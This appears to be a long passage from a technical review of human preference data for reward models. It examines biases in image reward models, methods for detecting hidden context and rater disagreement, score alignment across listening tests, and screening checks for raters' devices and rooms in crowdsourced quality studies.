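Researchers can look for such effects in image reward models that developers already use. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared nine scoring models by using them to train image generators for *inpainting*, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, a generator produced 16 versions, and a scoring model selected the best and worst. The researchers then trained the generator to favour the best one.

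Two of the scoring models, PickScore and HPSv2, pushed the results in different directions. PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons described in the first section, and HPSv2 was trained on the HPDv2 dataset. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the brightness, complexity and vividness of the trained generators' pictures.

| Generator | Scoring model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
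| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Training with HPSv2 produced brighter, busier and more colourful pictures than training with PickScore. The difference was large for BrushNet and small for FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the two scoring models have opposite biases, with PickScore favouring dim and muted images. These ratings show only that the scoring models differ from each other, because the ratings don't include pictures the generators made before this training.

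A reward model's bias can help or hurt, depending on the image generator being trained. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and GPT-4 gave them higher overall marks when BrushNet was trained with PickScore (82.7 out of 100) than with HPSv2 (79.9). HPSv2 did slightly better on the same benchmark for FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures were plainer.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers sampled 1,000 training pairs from each dataset and had GPT-4 rate the winning and losing images. The table shows how much higher the winners scored on average.

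| Dataset | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

This is good evidence that HPSv2 learned its bias from its training data. Training data explains PickScore's preference for dim images less well. If the winning and losing images were equally bright, PickScore had no obvious reason to learn a preference for either bright or dim ones.

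The comparison also doesn't show why the winners in HPDv2 were more colourful. Raters may simply like vivid pictures. But if that taste were universal, the winners in Pick-a-Pic should have been more vivid too, unless the two images in each pair had almost the same colours. For a weak preference $w$ and a difference in vividness $D$ between the images in a pair, the average gap between winners and losers is roughly

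$$\frac{w}{2}\times\text{average of }D^2$$

If the images in HPDv2 pairs differed three times as much in colour as those in Pick-a-Pic pairs, the gap would be nine times as large, even if both groups of raters had the same taste. Pick-a-Pic's raters may therefore like vivid colours even though the gap there is small.

The way images were paired could also create a bias that no rater had. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the images in HPDv2 came from ten different generators. Suppose the generators that produced fewer malformed hands also produced more vivid colours. Raters would prefer their images because of the hands, but a reward model could learn to reward the colour.

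Collection conditions are a third possibility, because the people judging images for the two datasets had different tasks. Pick-a-Pic users typed their own prompts and clicked on the image they preferred. HPDv2's raters ranked groups of images made from other people's prompts, and were told to put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt. People who care about their own prompt may forgive dull colours if the picture shows what they asked for.

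The type of screen is a less likely cause because both images in a comparison normally appear on the same screen, though the analysis by Yuan and colleagues includes no information about displays. The starting model can't explain the difference on its own, because HPSv2 and PickScore both began as versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Repeating the analysis on pairs of images from the same generator could test whether pairing, one of the remaining explanations, is the cause.

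### Attractive faces

A study of faces provides evidence that the rater's instructions matter. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The instructions described all the images as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

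The researchers looked only at the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws from an image generator could not affect the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

That difference between the instructions is less certain. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a test for an effect in only one direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.056. The effect also looks small in a simulated leaderboard built from the rankings, which set attractive generated faces against real ones that averaged 34 points lower in attractiveness. The ratings imply that the generated faces would win about 66% of comparisons under the fidelity instruction and 68% under the aesthetic one.

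Shared taste therefore seems to explain more of the bias than the wording does. Whether the bias is an artifact depends on what raters were asked. Raters asked which picture they prefer can reasonably consider how attractive the face is, but those asked to judge fidelity should not.

Two features of the study could exaggerate the bias. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so a high ranking may have raised the rating. The photographs may also have differed in quality. None was labeled "blurry" in the original dataset, but celebrities who look attractive in a photograph may have had better lighting or a better photographer.

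### The same bias in reward models

Mannering and colleagues tested reward models on altered versions of 100 photographs of faces. They used software to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "wearing a hat" or "attractive". They checked how closely each model's scores followed the strength of the change.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes |
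|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly related to CLIP's scores. Since several of these models started from CLIP, this suggests that they learned the bias from preference labels rather than from CLIP. But the software may also have changed other things, such as lighting or skin smoothness. On unaltered photographs, HPSv3's scores still correlated with people's ratings of attractiveness at 0.35, so differences in attractiveness could account for about 12% of the variation in its scores.

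The bias can override what a user asks for. The researchers gave the image generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its output to score higher on HPSv2.1. The faces' average attractiveness, rated from 0 to 1 by a separate model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, although HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found other unwanted changes when they adjusted images in the same way. After adjustment with HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the images of Black people as images of white people. ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces therefore doesn't mean it is unbiased. Abdel Magid and colleagues say such biases could come from the generators, the prompts, the raters or the design of the reward model, but their tests don't separate these sources.

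### Can instructions explain ImageReward?

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward has a smaller bias towards attractive faces because of how its developers collected the labels. Before ranking images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, its raters wrote descriptions and gave separate scores, which may have slowed them down and drawn their attention to faults. In the study of 47 people, those who took longer showed less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant. By contrast, Pick-a-Pic asked which image people personally preferred, and the instructions for the HPS datasets mentioned personal aesthetic appeal.

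The explanation is plausible, and the experiment with two instructions is consistent with it. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in several ways. It started from BLIP instead of CLIP, and it learned from about 137,000 preference labels, compared with over 500,000 for PickScore. Its raters also saw different images. If few of its training pairs contained faces that differed in attractiveness, the model would have had little chance to learn the bias, whatever the instructions were.

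In the face study, people ranked the same collection of faces under two instructions. The next step is to train a reward model on each set of rankings, which could settle this question. The 47 participants' rankings amount to about 5,600 comparisons in total, so a convincing experiment would probably need many more raters.

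## Can the effects be found and corrected in existing data?

Some effects can be found and corrected, depending on what the dataset includes. If it includes only the raters' choices, a developer can estimate how much disagreement the outputs don't explain, but not what caused it. Repeated judgments by the same people let a developer distinguish lasting differences between raters from inconsistency. If each rating is labeled with the test it came from, a model can learn a separate scale for each test. Records of the conditions under which people gave their ratings allow the most direct correction, unless a condition always coincided with one system or one group of raters.

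### When only the choices survive

*Distributional preference learning*, or DPL, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced to detect hidden context, gives each output a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which together describe a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

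$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's spread is 2 instead, A wins 69% of the time. Training adjusts the averages and spreads together to make the raters' choices as likely as possible.

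A pattern of choices can reveal the spread of an output's scores, though a single choice can't. An output with a wide spread loses to weak opponents and beats strong ones surprisingly often. In simulated data where a hidden variable affected only the top fifth of outputs, distributional preference learning (DPL) correctly gave those outputs wide spreads.

The last step is to calculate how much of the variation in scores the outputs explain:

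$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of }\mu}{\text{variance of }\mu+\text{average of }\sigma^2}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that hidden context plays no part. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated $r^2$ for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using the bell-curve version and a version that predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

| Labels used in training | $r^2$, bell curve | $r^2$, fixed levels |
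|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the labels lowered $r^2$ in both versions, as expected, but the researchers could see the drop only because they could also train on each kind of label separately. A value of 0.53 appears for mixed labels in one column and unmixed labels in the other, so someone with only the pooled data couldn't interpret it. $r^2$ also falls when the outputs are close in quality, because their averages vary less.

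A developer also can't tell from $r^2$ what is missing, because careless answers, different tastes and different headphones all widen the spread. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices aren't enough to distinguish such explanations without further assumptions. If raters split evenly between clips A and B, each rater may be choosing at random, half may always prefer A and half B, or everyone may think the clips are equal but have to pick one. All three cases produce the same data, however many labels the developer collects.

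Finding individual pairs that divide people is also hard. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested DPL on two chatbot datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair. It measured how often a method marked a contested pair as more contested than a pair that raters agreed on, where guessing would give 50%. The original bell-curve method scored 55% and 57% on the two datasets and predicted people's preferences less accurately than ordinary reward models. Versions that also learned from ties, the strength of each preference or raters' five-point scores reached 62% on one dataset and 65% on the other.

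Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the contested pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to causes such as length, format and unclear prompts rather than mistakes. None of their ten categories covers the rater's device or interface, which can't be identified from an answer's text. Raters who disagree about length, for example, could have different tastes or could be reading on screens of different sizes.

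A developer can still respond to a spread in scores without knowing its cause, by scoring each output near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the jailbreak prompts from the first section, using the score that an output would exceed 99% of the time. The harmful answer then scored higher on 20.3% of prompts with the bell-curve version and 13.4% with fixed levels, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixed labels. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. With DPL's average scores, the result was worse than the ordinary model's, so the improvement came from scoring outputs near the bottom of their range.

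This method would penalize both flaws and merits that are noticeable only under some collection conditions. It would mark down an image with a malformed hand that only desktop users noticed, but also a song with a bass line that only headphone users could enjoy.

### When rater identities and repeated items survive

If some raters judged the same pair twice, a developer can compare how often two people disagree with how often one person contradicts an earlier choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference measures lasting disagreement. In terms of each rater's own probability $p$ of choosing A, their result is

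$$D_{\text{different raters}}-D_{\text{same rater}}=2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

where each $D$ is a rate of disagreement. Suppose half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters disagree on 50% of occasions, but one rater's two answers differ on only 32%, which leaves a gap of 18 points. If everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50% and the gap would be zero. The formula assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

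A device can affect how often people disagree with each other or how often they contradict themselves. Someone who always listens on the same phone may keep disagreeing with headphone users, while someone who switches to headphones between sessions may seem inconsistent. Saravanan and colleagues warn that lasting disagreement may reflect either real differences in values or irrelevant circumstances.

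Ghafouri and colleagues propose using consistency to decide which labels to trust. Their diagnostics compare a rater's answers to the same item at different times, to reworded items, to the same options in reverse order, and to different items about the same value. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. After reading the cases, they judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 and had formed one on the spot in 14. Most of the rest looked like misunderstandings or inattention.

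The researchers then examined the harm ratings in PluriHarms and report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The details suggest a smaller effect. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most gave a score above 50 on the 100-point scale. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. These total 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flipped the label for only about 11% of prompts.

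The more consistent half also gave scores 13 points higher on average, so dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

### Careless raters or different views?

The excluded raters might have answered carelessly, or they might have found the prompts less harmful. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts into themes and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores varied about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

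But the prompts within a theme were meant to differ in severity. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from completely harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150 prompts that covered the whole range. A rater who carefully gives mild theft prompts 10 and severe ones 90 could have a ratio close to 1, while a rater who gives every theft prompt 80 and every privacy prompt 20 would look almost perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic over those who judge by severity.

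Li and colleagues also found that raters' backgrounds predict their views. For example, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits do not predict inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group. But this is weak evidence that the excluded raters shared the others' views, because the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

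Inconsistency correlates strongly with lower harm ratings (−0.65), so the filter disproportionately removes lenient raters, whatever the reason. Carelessness could also produce this pattern, if random answers pulled people's averages down towards 50. Having the same people rate the same prompts again would help to tell carelessness from a different view, since raters with a different view should give similar low scores the second time.

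The result shows that some majority labels depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the remaining labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Consistency checks would also miss a rater who always listens through the same poor loudspeaker.

### When the source test is known

Scores from different listening tests are not directly comparable. In the five speech tests that Cooper and Yamagishi compared, the same synthesised clip scored anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5.

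*AlignNet* (Pieper and Voran, 2024) handles differences in scoring between listening tests by splitting the predictor in two. The first part gives each audio clip a provisional score. The second part, the Aligner, takes that score and the name of the dataset and predicts the score that listeners in that test would have given. The Aligner must leave scores unchanged for one reference dataset, so that dataset's scale becomes the common scale for provisional scores. The Aligner can then convert the same provisional score to 1.8 for one test and 4.5 for another.

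Training starts with the reference dataset alone. The researchers then add the other datasets, giving each equal weight regardless of size. During the first pass through the combined data, only the Aligner changes, so that it learns the differences between the scales before the audio part adapts. The Aligner has about 1,100 adjustable numbers, compared with 1.2 million in the audio part. It can learn a curve for each dataset, so it can lower the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones.

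Pieper and Voran tested AlignNet on 13 speech datasets in two groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores for clips left out of training.

| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets pooled | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Pooled, with a linear correction for each dataset | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| One dataset first, then all | 0.84 | 0.94 |
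| One dataset first, then all, with the Aligner | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement over pooling came from starting with one dataset, before the Aligner was used. The Aligner added almost nothing with the larger datasets, and part of its gain on the smaller ones could come from accounting for differences in the datasets' average scores. But correlations also rose within eight of the nine datasets, which suggests that the audio part had learned more from the combined ratings. Some of these figures are imprecise because the smallest dataset had only about 24 test clips.

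AlignNet uses a dataset's name to stand for everything distinctive about a test, including its mix of systems, the listeners' language, their headphones and the question they answered. It can adjust for the combined effect of these differences without identifying which ones caused it. However, it always gives two clips with the same provisional score the same prediction for a given test. If listeners in a noisy room missed the hiss in one clip but heard the distortion in another, this kind of adjustment could not restore the right order.

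The method also depends on similar sounds appearing in several datasets. If one test contains only systems unlike those in the other datasets, and listeners give them low scores, the model can't easily separate the effect of bad systems from that of strict listeners. Pieper and Voran have not yet tested AlignNet on datasets it wasn't trained on.

### When the conditions were logged

If the dataset records the conditions, a developer can make them an input to the reward model, as the video model in an earlier section does with screens. The score of an output then depends on the condition $z$ as well:

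$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A,z)-s(B,z))}}$$

During training, $z$ is the condition recorded in the dataset for each judgment. When the trained model scores new outputs, the developer chooses one value of $z$ for all of them. The model must allow the condition to change the weight of particular properties, because an effect that raises both scores equally cancels out when the two outputs are compared.

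In the earlier example, two images differ only in sharpness. Phone users choose between them at random, and desktop users choose the sharper one 73% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from each group scores the sharper image about 0.47 points higher for everyone. A model that also receives the device as an input can learn a gap of 0 on phones and 1 on desktops. The developer can then use the desktop scores, or average the phone and desktop scores in proportion to the intended audience. For an audience with 20% phone users, the average gap would be 0.8.

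Some conditions affect only one of the two outputs. For example, a model trained on the compar:IA votes could learn how much a replay counts against an answer, and then score every answer as if it had streamed normally.

This works only if the dataset contains enough different combinations. Suppose that system X's clips were always 6 decibels louder than system Y's, and that X's wins imply a gap of 0.5 points. If $w$ is the advantage of being louder, the data show only that

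$$(s_X-s_Y)+w=0.5$$

X could be better by 0.5 with no effect of loudness, or the systems could be equal and loudness could account for the whole gap. More comparisons of the same kind would not show how much of the gap is due to loudness. A developer could use the speech audit's estimate of $w$, 0.46, which would leave X ahead by 0.04. But the audit's margin of error runs from 0.19 to 0.71, so the corrected gap could be anything from 0.31 in X's favour to 0.21 in Y's.

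Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, demonstrate the problem using the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They gave the reward model the question that each label answered. In the original dataset, people judged helpfulness on one kind of prompt and harmlessness on another, so the researchers filled in the missing combinations with synthetic labels. They then varied how often the question matched the kind of prompt.

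When each kind of prompt was always paired with the same question in the training data, the models did well on those pairings, but their accuracy fell to just below 55% when they had to judge one kind of prompt by the other question. This happened with all three designs, including one trained to keep information about the question out of its internal description of the answers. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched pairs, and the design that kept out information about the question then helped most.

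A developer who tests a correction on data with the same correlations as the training set could think it works when it doesn't. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in chatbot answers. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two properties tended to pull in opposite directions, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

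Differences between groups of raters cause a similar problem. If all the audio professionals wore headphones and everyone else used phones, setting the model's input to "headphones" would produce scores that reflect professionals' tastes as well as their equipment. Recording who was a professional wouldn't fix this, because no professional used a phone. When people write their own prompts, phone users may also ask for different things, which makes the effect of the device harder to isolate.

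Before attempting a correction, a developer can count the judgments in the dataset for each combination of condition, system and group of raters. If a combination has no judgments, the correction model's estimate for it comes from the model's assumptions, and only new judgments can check it.

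## What should a data collection record and control?

A data collection should control anything that only raters experience, such as the order of the outputs or the layout of the form. Deciding whether to control devices and surroundings is harder, because they affect users too. Giving all raters the same conditions makes small differences in quality easier to detect, but ratings from people whose conditions resemble those of the intended users better predict what users will prefer.

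### Standardise or sample?

Standardising rating conditions works well when the conditions differ only in how much raters can hear or see. If headphone listeners notice a click and phone users don't, removing the click helps the first group and doesn't hurt the second. Raters with good headphones in a quiet room will find the click with the fewest labels. Sampling across conditions is necessary when the conditions change which output people prefer. If phone users like a clip with extra treble and headphone users find it harsh, labels from one group can't show what the other prefers.

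*Investigating the impact of stereo processing* (2025) is an example of when to standardise listening conditions, because a single loudspeaker would have hidden the stereo processing it examined. Its 16 main listeners, all music students, worked in acoustically damped rooms with the same model of closed-back headphones.

The standard procedure for testing noise suppression in phone calls uses only raters who are native speakers of the language in the recordings, although many callers are not native speakers. In *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms*, Naderi, Mittag and colleagues (2020) had native German speakers rate German, English and Mandarin recordings with the same 12 kinds of damage. They then compared each pair of kinds for significant differences in speech quality. The English recordings led to a different conclusion from the German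 ones in 8 of the 66 comparisons, and the Mandarin recordings in 5. Chance may explain some of these changes, but the researchers recommend testing with a representative sample of the service's target population. The same reasoning supports testing on a representative sample of users' devices.

A study that samples everyday conditions instead of controlling them needs more raters. Pinson and Janowski (2014), in *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation*, describe an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard that recommends at least 24 people for most tests in a controlled room. It recommends 35 for tests in a public place, such as a cafeteria or a bus, because distractions make ratings less accurate.

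A developer can also sample a range of one condition and standardise another. For *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026), researchers took a calibrated tablet and one model of headphones to older people's homes. They wanted people of different ages and degrees of hearing loss to use the same equipment. Listeners could adjust the volume once before the test, and 86% chose a level within 4 decibels of the default.

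### How well the checks for sound work

Most developers can't visit raters at home. They can instead use Recommendation P.808, the standard for online speech tests discussed in the section on sound. The ITU describes it as complementary to laboratory tests. Naderi and Cutler built the procedure into a web page, described in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020). A rater's first session includes a hearing test and questions about language and equipment. The page then checks that the rater is using both earpieces and that the room is quiet enough.

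Raters next hear training clips that cover the whole range of quality, so that they start with similar ideas of "bad" and "excellent". The rating task has about 12 clips. One is a trap, in which a voice tells the rater to choose a particular score, and the researchers already know the quality of another.

To test the checks, Naderi and Cutler ran the same study on five days with different raters. They compared four noise-suppression models with untreated speech, and calculated separate scores for submissions that passed each check and those that failed it. The table shows how closely the results agreed across the five days, where 1 is perfect agreement.

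| Check | Submissions that passed | Submissions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of known quality | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Quiet room | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Headset detected by the browser | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| All checks together | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The first two checks look useful, but less so than the table suggests. About 89% of submissions passed the full set of checks, so the scores in the last column come from far fewer ratings and would agree less even if those ratings were equally good. Across all five runs, only eight submissions failed the trap question. Naderi and Cutler keep it because earlier studies found that its presence alone makes raters more careful. They did not test the effect of leaving out the training clips.

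Detecting headsets through the browser did not help, as it found one in only 40.1% of sessions. Browsers often don't list headphones that lack a microphone. Tests that rely on hearing are more promising. *SPHERE* (2026) describes a test that plays speech and tones to one ear at a time. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) uses Huggins pitch, a faint tone that listeners hear when each ear receives a slightly different version of the same noise. The tone is hard to hear through loudspeakers because the two versions mix in the air. Raters had to pass this test every hour.

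### The room test

The check for a quiet room comes from Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*. In a laboratory, they played people pairs of speech clips, one with more hiss than the other, to find the smallest difference each person could reliably hear. For the 19 people in the analysis, this difference averaged 9.9 decibels in silence and 11.3 in street noise of 50 decibels. The listening device mattered more, with averages of 9.3 decibels for people's own headphones and 12.4 for loudspeakers. The test therefore measures the combined effect of a rater's hearing, listening device and room.

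In the online version, raters hear four pairs of clips and, for each pair, pick the better clip or say that they can't detect a difference. Naderi and Möller tried several versions of the test and let everyone continue to the rating task, so that they could compare the scores of raters who passed and raters who failed with a laboratory's.

| Version of the test | Submissions that failed | Rank correlation with laboratory, passed | Rank correlation with laboratory, failed |
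|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: 10 dB difference, at least 1 of 4 correct | 15% | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Strict: 6 dB difference, at least 3 of 4 correct | 61% | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Someone who picks one of the three answers at random has a $1-(2/3)^4$, or 80%, chance of getting at least one pair right and passing the lenient version. It probably catches mainly people who keep answering that they hear no difference. Only about 12 submissions failed it, so their low agreement with the laboratory is partly noise. A random guesser has an 11% chance of passing the strict version. More submissions failed the strict version than passed it, but those that passed agreed better with the laboratory, which is stronger evidence that the test works. Naderi and Möller nevertheless recommend the lenient version because the strict one rejects so many people.

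Raters who failed gave higher marks to clips with background noise, as expected from masking, and lower marks to clips that were too quiet. But in the phone experiment described in the section on sound, quiet clips got higher marks when people rated them outside the laboratory. Because the direction of the effect on quiet clips is uncertain, screening out noisy rooms is safer than correcting the scores from them.

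### How well the checks for video work

*A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) adapts the ITU laboratory standard P.910. To check screen brightness and room light, raters look at a grid of 16 grey squares, some of which contain a circle or triangle that differs from the square's shade by four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Raters count the shapes and adjust the screen or the lighting until they get the number right. They then count the shapes in a second grid without feedback, and the researchers use that answer to filter the results.

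Another check estimates how far raters are sitting from the screen. The right distance is 1.5 times the screen's height. Raters see three pairs of images and say whether one image in each pair is sharper. The blur in the first pair is visible mostly to people who are too close, the blur in the second to people at the right distance, and the blur in the third even to people who are too far away. Someone who sees the blur in the third pair but not in the second is probably too far away.

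The researchers compared raters' scores with scores from a laboratory. The table shows the typical gap between them in points on a five-point scale, after a linear adjustment for overall differences between the two tests.

| Check | Correlation, passed | Correlation, failed | Typical gap, passed | Typical gap, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of known quality | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Brightness pattern | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
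| Viewing distance | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Eyesight | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Group size again explains part of the difference. The scores in the first two rows come from raters who passed every check and are based on an average of 104 ratings per clip. Scores from raters who failed the brightness check are based on 17, and accuracy kept improving up to about 40 ratings per clip. The evidence for the eyesight test is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.039 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

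The distance check may detect carelessness as well as distance. Results from people who seemed to be too far away had a correlation of 0.87 with the laboratory results, compared with 0.79 for people whose answers didn't fit any particular distance.

Naderi and Cutler also ran the study without some of the checks. The correlation with the laboratory results was 0.95 for the complete procedure, 0.91 without the screen calibration and brightness check, and 0.92 without trap clips. But when they repeated the complete procedure on five different days, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, so most of the drop could be ordinary variation between groups of raters.

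Raters who pass every check can still score clips differently from a laboratory. With the complete procedure, 16% of clips received significantly different scores from the laboratory's, and half of these were clips with the heaviest compression. The researchers suspect screen size, because the laboratory used a 40-inch display and raters typically had screens of 11 to 24 inches.

### Measuring a screen with a bank card

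A web page can read a screen's resolution but usually not its physical size. To measure the size, a study can ask raters to hold a bank card against the screen and resize a picture of a card until the two match. Bank cards are all the same size, so the width of the matched picture in pixels gives the number of pixels per millimetre.

Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026), in *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, tested this on iPhones, whose true screen size they could look up. The task took about nine seconds. Of 534 people, 59% came within 2 millimetres of the card's 54-millimetre short side, and 27% were off by 10 millimetres or more. An error of 2 millimetres is under 4%, accurate enough for most purposes, but 10 millimetres is about 19%. A developer who trusted every result would misjudge screen size by at least that much for about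 a quarter of the raters.

Having people do the task twice can reveal some of these errors. In a separate experiment on desktop computers, 78% of people produced two sizes less than 20 pixels apart, while 16% were off by at least 50 pixels. For phones, looking up the size from the resolution is more reliable when it works, but it failed for about 7% of the iPhone users.

The researchers wanted to find careless participants, not measure screens. After they removed people with large errors, the remaining data fit standard models of pointing and tapping more closely. It is unknown whether removing such people would also improve preference labels.

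### What to store with each comparison

Pinson and Janowski describe an ITU standard that requires researchers to report the noise level, the lighting, the viewing distance, the monitor's type and size, and the audio system, and to include a photograph of the room. The ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), the current version of P.910, also has a section on mandatory reporting. One description is enough for a laboratory, but remote raters' conditions can differ for every comparison.

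| Field | What to store | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Headphone or phone model; screen size and resolution | Separate scores for each type of device |
| Output level | Volume or brightness setting, and any change during the session | A check for hidden faults and for a preference for louder clips |
| Order | Which output came first, or was on the left | An estimate of the position effect |
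| Interface version | Exact question, layout and software release | Separating labels from before and after a change |
| Trial number | Position in the session, with the time | A check for drift and fatigue |
| Response time | Time from the first display or play to the choice | Finding choices made too fast to be careful |
| Replays | Every play and pause | Knowing how much of each clip the rater heard |

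Software can log the last five automatically with almost no extra effort. Presentation order is worth storing even when it is counterbalanced, because the position effect may differ between outputs. The interface version can matter in ways nobody planned, as with compar:IA's replayed answers. Naderi and Cutler's video software logs replays, and raters watched only 6.3% of videos more than once.

The output level is the hardest to record. An app can read the brightness setting, as in the Android video study, but not how much light the screen gives off. A web page can't measure how loud a sound is at the ear. The raters in *SPHERE* set a comfortable volume while listening to spoken digits in noise and were told not to change it afterwards. This keeps the level steady for each rater, but how it differs between raters remains unknown.

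The dataset should also include the results of the checks. If it stores only the ratings that passed, nobody can later test whether a different threshold would have been better.

### What recent datasets disclose

Recent studies of audio and image quality often describe the equipment, at least for the study as a whole. The 2025 stereo study and the 2026 study of older listeners both name the headphone model. Raters in SPHERE had to declare whether they used over-ear, on-ear or in-ear headphones or built-in speakers. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) reports that raters needed a computer with a screen resolution of at least 1920 by 1080, and that most had 13-, 22- or 32-inch displays.

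The preference datasets in earlier sections include less information about equipment. Researchers could use Music Arena's logs to study listening behaviour and the compar:IA data to study speed, but they could not use these or HPSv3 to find out whether people with different devices prefer different outputs.

### Cost, exclusion and privacy

Checks take time. The room test adds eight clips to a session in which people rate about 12. Naderi and Cutler reduced total working time by 40% by letting people who passed skip the test for the next 30 minutes, but this risks missing noise that starts during that period. Rejected work is a larger expense, since a developer who wants 100 usable submissions would need to collect about 118 with the lenient room test and 256 with the strict one.

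Strict checks can also remove careful people. In the 2025 image study, raters scored how much worse a compressed image looked than the original, from 0 for no difference to 100 for severe damage. Some trap questions showed two identical images, so the right answer was 0. Others showed the most compressed version, for which the researchers expected a score near 100. They calculated each batch's accuracy on these questions and discarded the 104 of 179 batches that fell below 0.67.

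Many discarded batches had an accuracy of around 0.5, which random clicking would produce. But if there were equal numbers of both kinds of trap, a rater who saw no difference in any pair and always answered 0 would also score 0.5, so the check can't distinguish a careless rater from one with a poor screen. Even a rater who noticed the damage but rated it a mild 30 out of 100 would score only 0.65 and lose the whole batch. This is plausible because the study covered only fairly high-quality images.

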